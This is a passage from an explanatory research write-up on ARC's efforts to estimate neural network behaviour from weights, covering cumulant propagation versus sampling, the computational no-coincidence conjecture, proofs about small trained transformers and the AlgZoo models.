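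The 2 by 2 matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), shows how the calculation begins. If the two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the weighted sums at the two neurons are also normally distributed, with variances 9 and 41 and covariance 12. The average of ReLU over a normal distribution with mean 0 is about 0.399 times the standard deviation, so the neurons' average outputs are 1.20 and 2.55. If the network adds these outputs, its average output is 3.75. This result is exact up to rounding and doesn't require running the network.

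With more layers, the calculation becomes approximate, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so the sums in the next layer are no longer exactly normal. The distribution of these sums can be described by numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

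The method computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order $K$. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple, exact way. For the nonlinear function, it uses a series of polynomials and drops the less important terms. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related signals, so its input is close to normally distributed and the dropped terms are small. The squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows.

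Sampling takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations to reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, while the best version of cumulant propagation takes $n/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinear functions, when the target $\varepsilon^2$ is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller. They then tested ReLU networks of width 256. With four hidden layers, their method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

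The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that each output was 1 if a neuron's input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated the probability of a 1. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, their method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such events.

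Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth because its approximation errors build up. At width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight layers its most elaborate version did worse.

A public contest that ARC ran with AIcrowd confirmed the problem. The networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. A contestant, jamesrahenry, estimated that formulas stop beating sampling at about 24 layers when the width is 64, and beyond 48 layers when it is 1,024. A random network is therefore easy to analyse with formulas only if it is wide enough for its depth.

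### Why training breaks the method

Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third always equals the product of the other two. Any two are independent, so the means and covariances match those of three separate coin flips. If a later neuron fires only when all three are +1, a calculation based on means and covariances predicts that it fires on 1/8 of inputs, but it actually fires on 1/4. The difference appears only in the third-order cumulant of the three neurons.

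In a random network, relations among three or more neurons are weak, and nothing makes the next layer depend on any particular one. But training can create a strong relation among three neurons and another neuron that depends on it. ARC therefore expects certain high-order terms to matter much more in trained networks. A method can't keep every term, because a layer of 256 neurons has 2.8 million groups of three and about $3\times10^{17}$ groups of ten.

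ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the same difficulty in a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest. ARC's partial method for this case represents the network as a polynomial and learns the important coefficients during training.

Wu and colleagues also found some experimental evidence when they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that their estimates may have become less reliable once the weights were partly trained.

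ARC proposes splitting the weights into a learned part and a random part. An algorithm would keep a record of which high-order relations matter, update it at each training step, and treat everything else as noise. The rainbow networks in the previous sections are a simple case of this split. But ARC has no general solution even for estimating the volume of a region bounded by random planes whose directions follow an arbitrary covariance.

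Sampling estimates average behaviour as well on trained networks as on random ones, so losing this method matters most for behaviour too rare for sampling to find.

### Whether unlikely behaviour always has an explanation

A method that uses learned structure can succeed only if that structure explains the behaviour being studied. Mathematicians often make a similar assumption, that an unlikely pattern has an explanation. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, they would expect to find a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers and turns it into a precise conjecture.

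The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn $3n$ input bits into $3n$ output bits in such a way that different inputs always give different outputs. The unlikely property is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. For $n=10$, there are about a million inputs ending in ten zeros, and each has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of giving such an output. A random circuit should therefore produce about 1,024 of these outputs. The chance of none is about

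$$e^{-2^n}=e^{-1024}\approx10^{-445}.$$

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind, in the sense that a single efficient checking algorithm accepts at least one short piece of advice for each circuit with the property, but accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits.

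The checker is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice is weaker than a proof. If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The advice also doesn't have to be understandable to a person, and the conjecture gives no method for finding it.

ARC cares about this because a trained network also has an unlikely property: it predicts its training data far better than a random network would. If the conjecture proved false, ARC might lose confidence that neural networks can be explained in its sense, and change direction.

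Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with depth proportional to $\log n$. Each network takes a list of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, and produces $n$ outputs. The unlikely property is that no input list makes all the outputs negative. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their version is true. They think that if the original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

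Their version seems to need a fix. There are $2^n$ inputs, and each makes all $n$ outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input and would therefore have the property. No checker could then accept every network with the property while rejecting 99% of random ones. Requiring that the first half of the outputs are never all negative would make the property extremely rare.

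Even a repaired version would not settle whether the conjecture holds for trained networks. A counterexample would show that some networks have unlikely properties without a checkable reason, but gradient descent might never find such networks, because it improves a network through many small steps, each responding to a measurable error.

### Proofs about small trained transformers

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tested how much understanding a trained network helps to prove facts about it. They trained small transformers from 151 random seeds to output the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed lower limit on a model's accuracy, and compared them by how much computation each needed and how close its limit came to the true accuracy.

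Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 16.8 million possible inputs, and running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. The shorter proofs use the fact that the model gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most, which let one calculation cover many inputs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the model gave stronger ones.

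Noise was a problem for the shortest proofs. The useful pattern in each weight matrix lay mostly in a few directions, and the rest looked random. To prove anything from the pattern alone, Gross and colleagues had to show that the leftover parts of several matrices could not combine to change the network's answer.

A calculation with ideal noise shows why this takes so much computation. The product of four large square matrices of independent noise, each with singular values between 0 and 2, barely changes the length of a typical input and stretches no input by more than a factor of about 3.5. But a proof that uses only the largest singular value of each matrix can't guarantee a bound below $2^4=16$. A tighter guarantee requires examining the product itself, which takes more computation.

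The leftover parts were not quite random either. Gross and colleagues replaced them with random noise that had similar statistics, and found that the error from the trained leftovers was about four standard deviations worse than the error from the noise. Treating the leftovers as random would have shortened the argument but made the answer too optimistic.

### Trained models with 8 to 1,408 weights

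ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of even smaller trained models, released as a challenge for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The models perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands models with up to 32 weights, but it has not fully understood the next largest one it has studied closely, which has 432.

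ARC holds that a full explanation of a model must give an estimate of the model's accuracy, calculated from the weights. The explanation should also contain no more "surprise" than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC measures surprise in bits, and checking a fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit.

The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and compares two numbers. Its output is linear within each of a few regions, which ARC checked one at a time. From these checks, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The checks used about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the selection that training applied.

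This approach is infeasible for larger models because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The 32-weight model finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. To analyse it, ARC had to use approximate symmetries in the weights, and the resulting estimate was only about as efficient as sampling.

The 432-weight model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers one at a time, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found some clear structure in it. Two neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. When a number $x$ arrives, they update as follows:

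$$h_2\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4),\qquad h_4\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(x-h_2-h_4).$$

If the numbers are 2, 5 and 3, the pair $(h_2,h_4)$ goes from (0, 0) to (0, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 0). The two values always add up to the largest number seen so far. Three more neurons compare the latest number with the largest of various subsets of the list. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron model that reaches 99% accuracy.

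Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not explain. ARC also could not control the errors from treating small weights as zero, so its partial understanding did not produce a good estimate of the model's accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this model. When it announced the 2026 contest, ARC still described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

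By comparison, the random networks on which ARC beat sampling by a factor of over 100 had 327,680 weights. Training alone may not explain why the 432-weight model was difficult, because that model is narrow and uses the same weights at every step, and ARC expects random networks with repeated weights to be much more difficult than ordinary ones. The comparison still needs a random network with the same 16 neurons and ten steps as a control. If ARC's methods also failed on that network, the architecture would explain much of the difficulty.

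### What non-randomness does to the analogy

The evidence that trained weights are far from random removes one reason for pessimism about analysing trained networks. The belief that random 3-SAT formulas are hard to refute applies to only one distribution, and trained networks don't come from that distribution or any known to be equivalent.

ARC expects the structure in trained networks to make them easier to analyse. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing one catastrophe by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who could tell from the weights that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

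A developer can also record every step of training, whereas someone searching for a planted clique in a random graph sees only the finished graph. ARC conjectures that an algorithm with access to the training process could build an explanation of the network during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. If so, the difficulty of explaining a finished network from scratch would matter much less.

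In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who now leads ARC, separates two claims in this position. Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives a less than even chance to the second claim, that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network was. Only the second claim would make trained networks practical to analyse, and results about spectra or pruning are weak evidence for or against it.

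The main challenge to the first claim is Scott Aaronson's suspicion that a network might avoid bad outputs without there being a short, checkable reason why. Structure elsewhere in the weights would not rule this out. A network can have strong outliers, readable neurons and a short description, but its behaviour on one rare input may still depend on the part of the weights that looks like noise.

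Some structure may also be unhelpful for analysis. ARC gives the example of a model that begins by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. A short description of the weights might then not be the one an analyst needs. Soltanalian's networks are a similar example, because their structure is completely visible but checking every input is still hard. Both examples are artificial, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces anything like them.

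The cumulant results count more directly against the optimistic view. They concern a method that works for random weights but stops working as the weights move away from random, and no general method has replaced it. AlgZoo shows that the search for a replacement is at an early stage, but it is weak evidence that none exists, because a small group of researchers has studied those models for a short time, compared with decades of work on random hard problems.

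Christiano thinks there is about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
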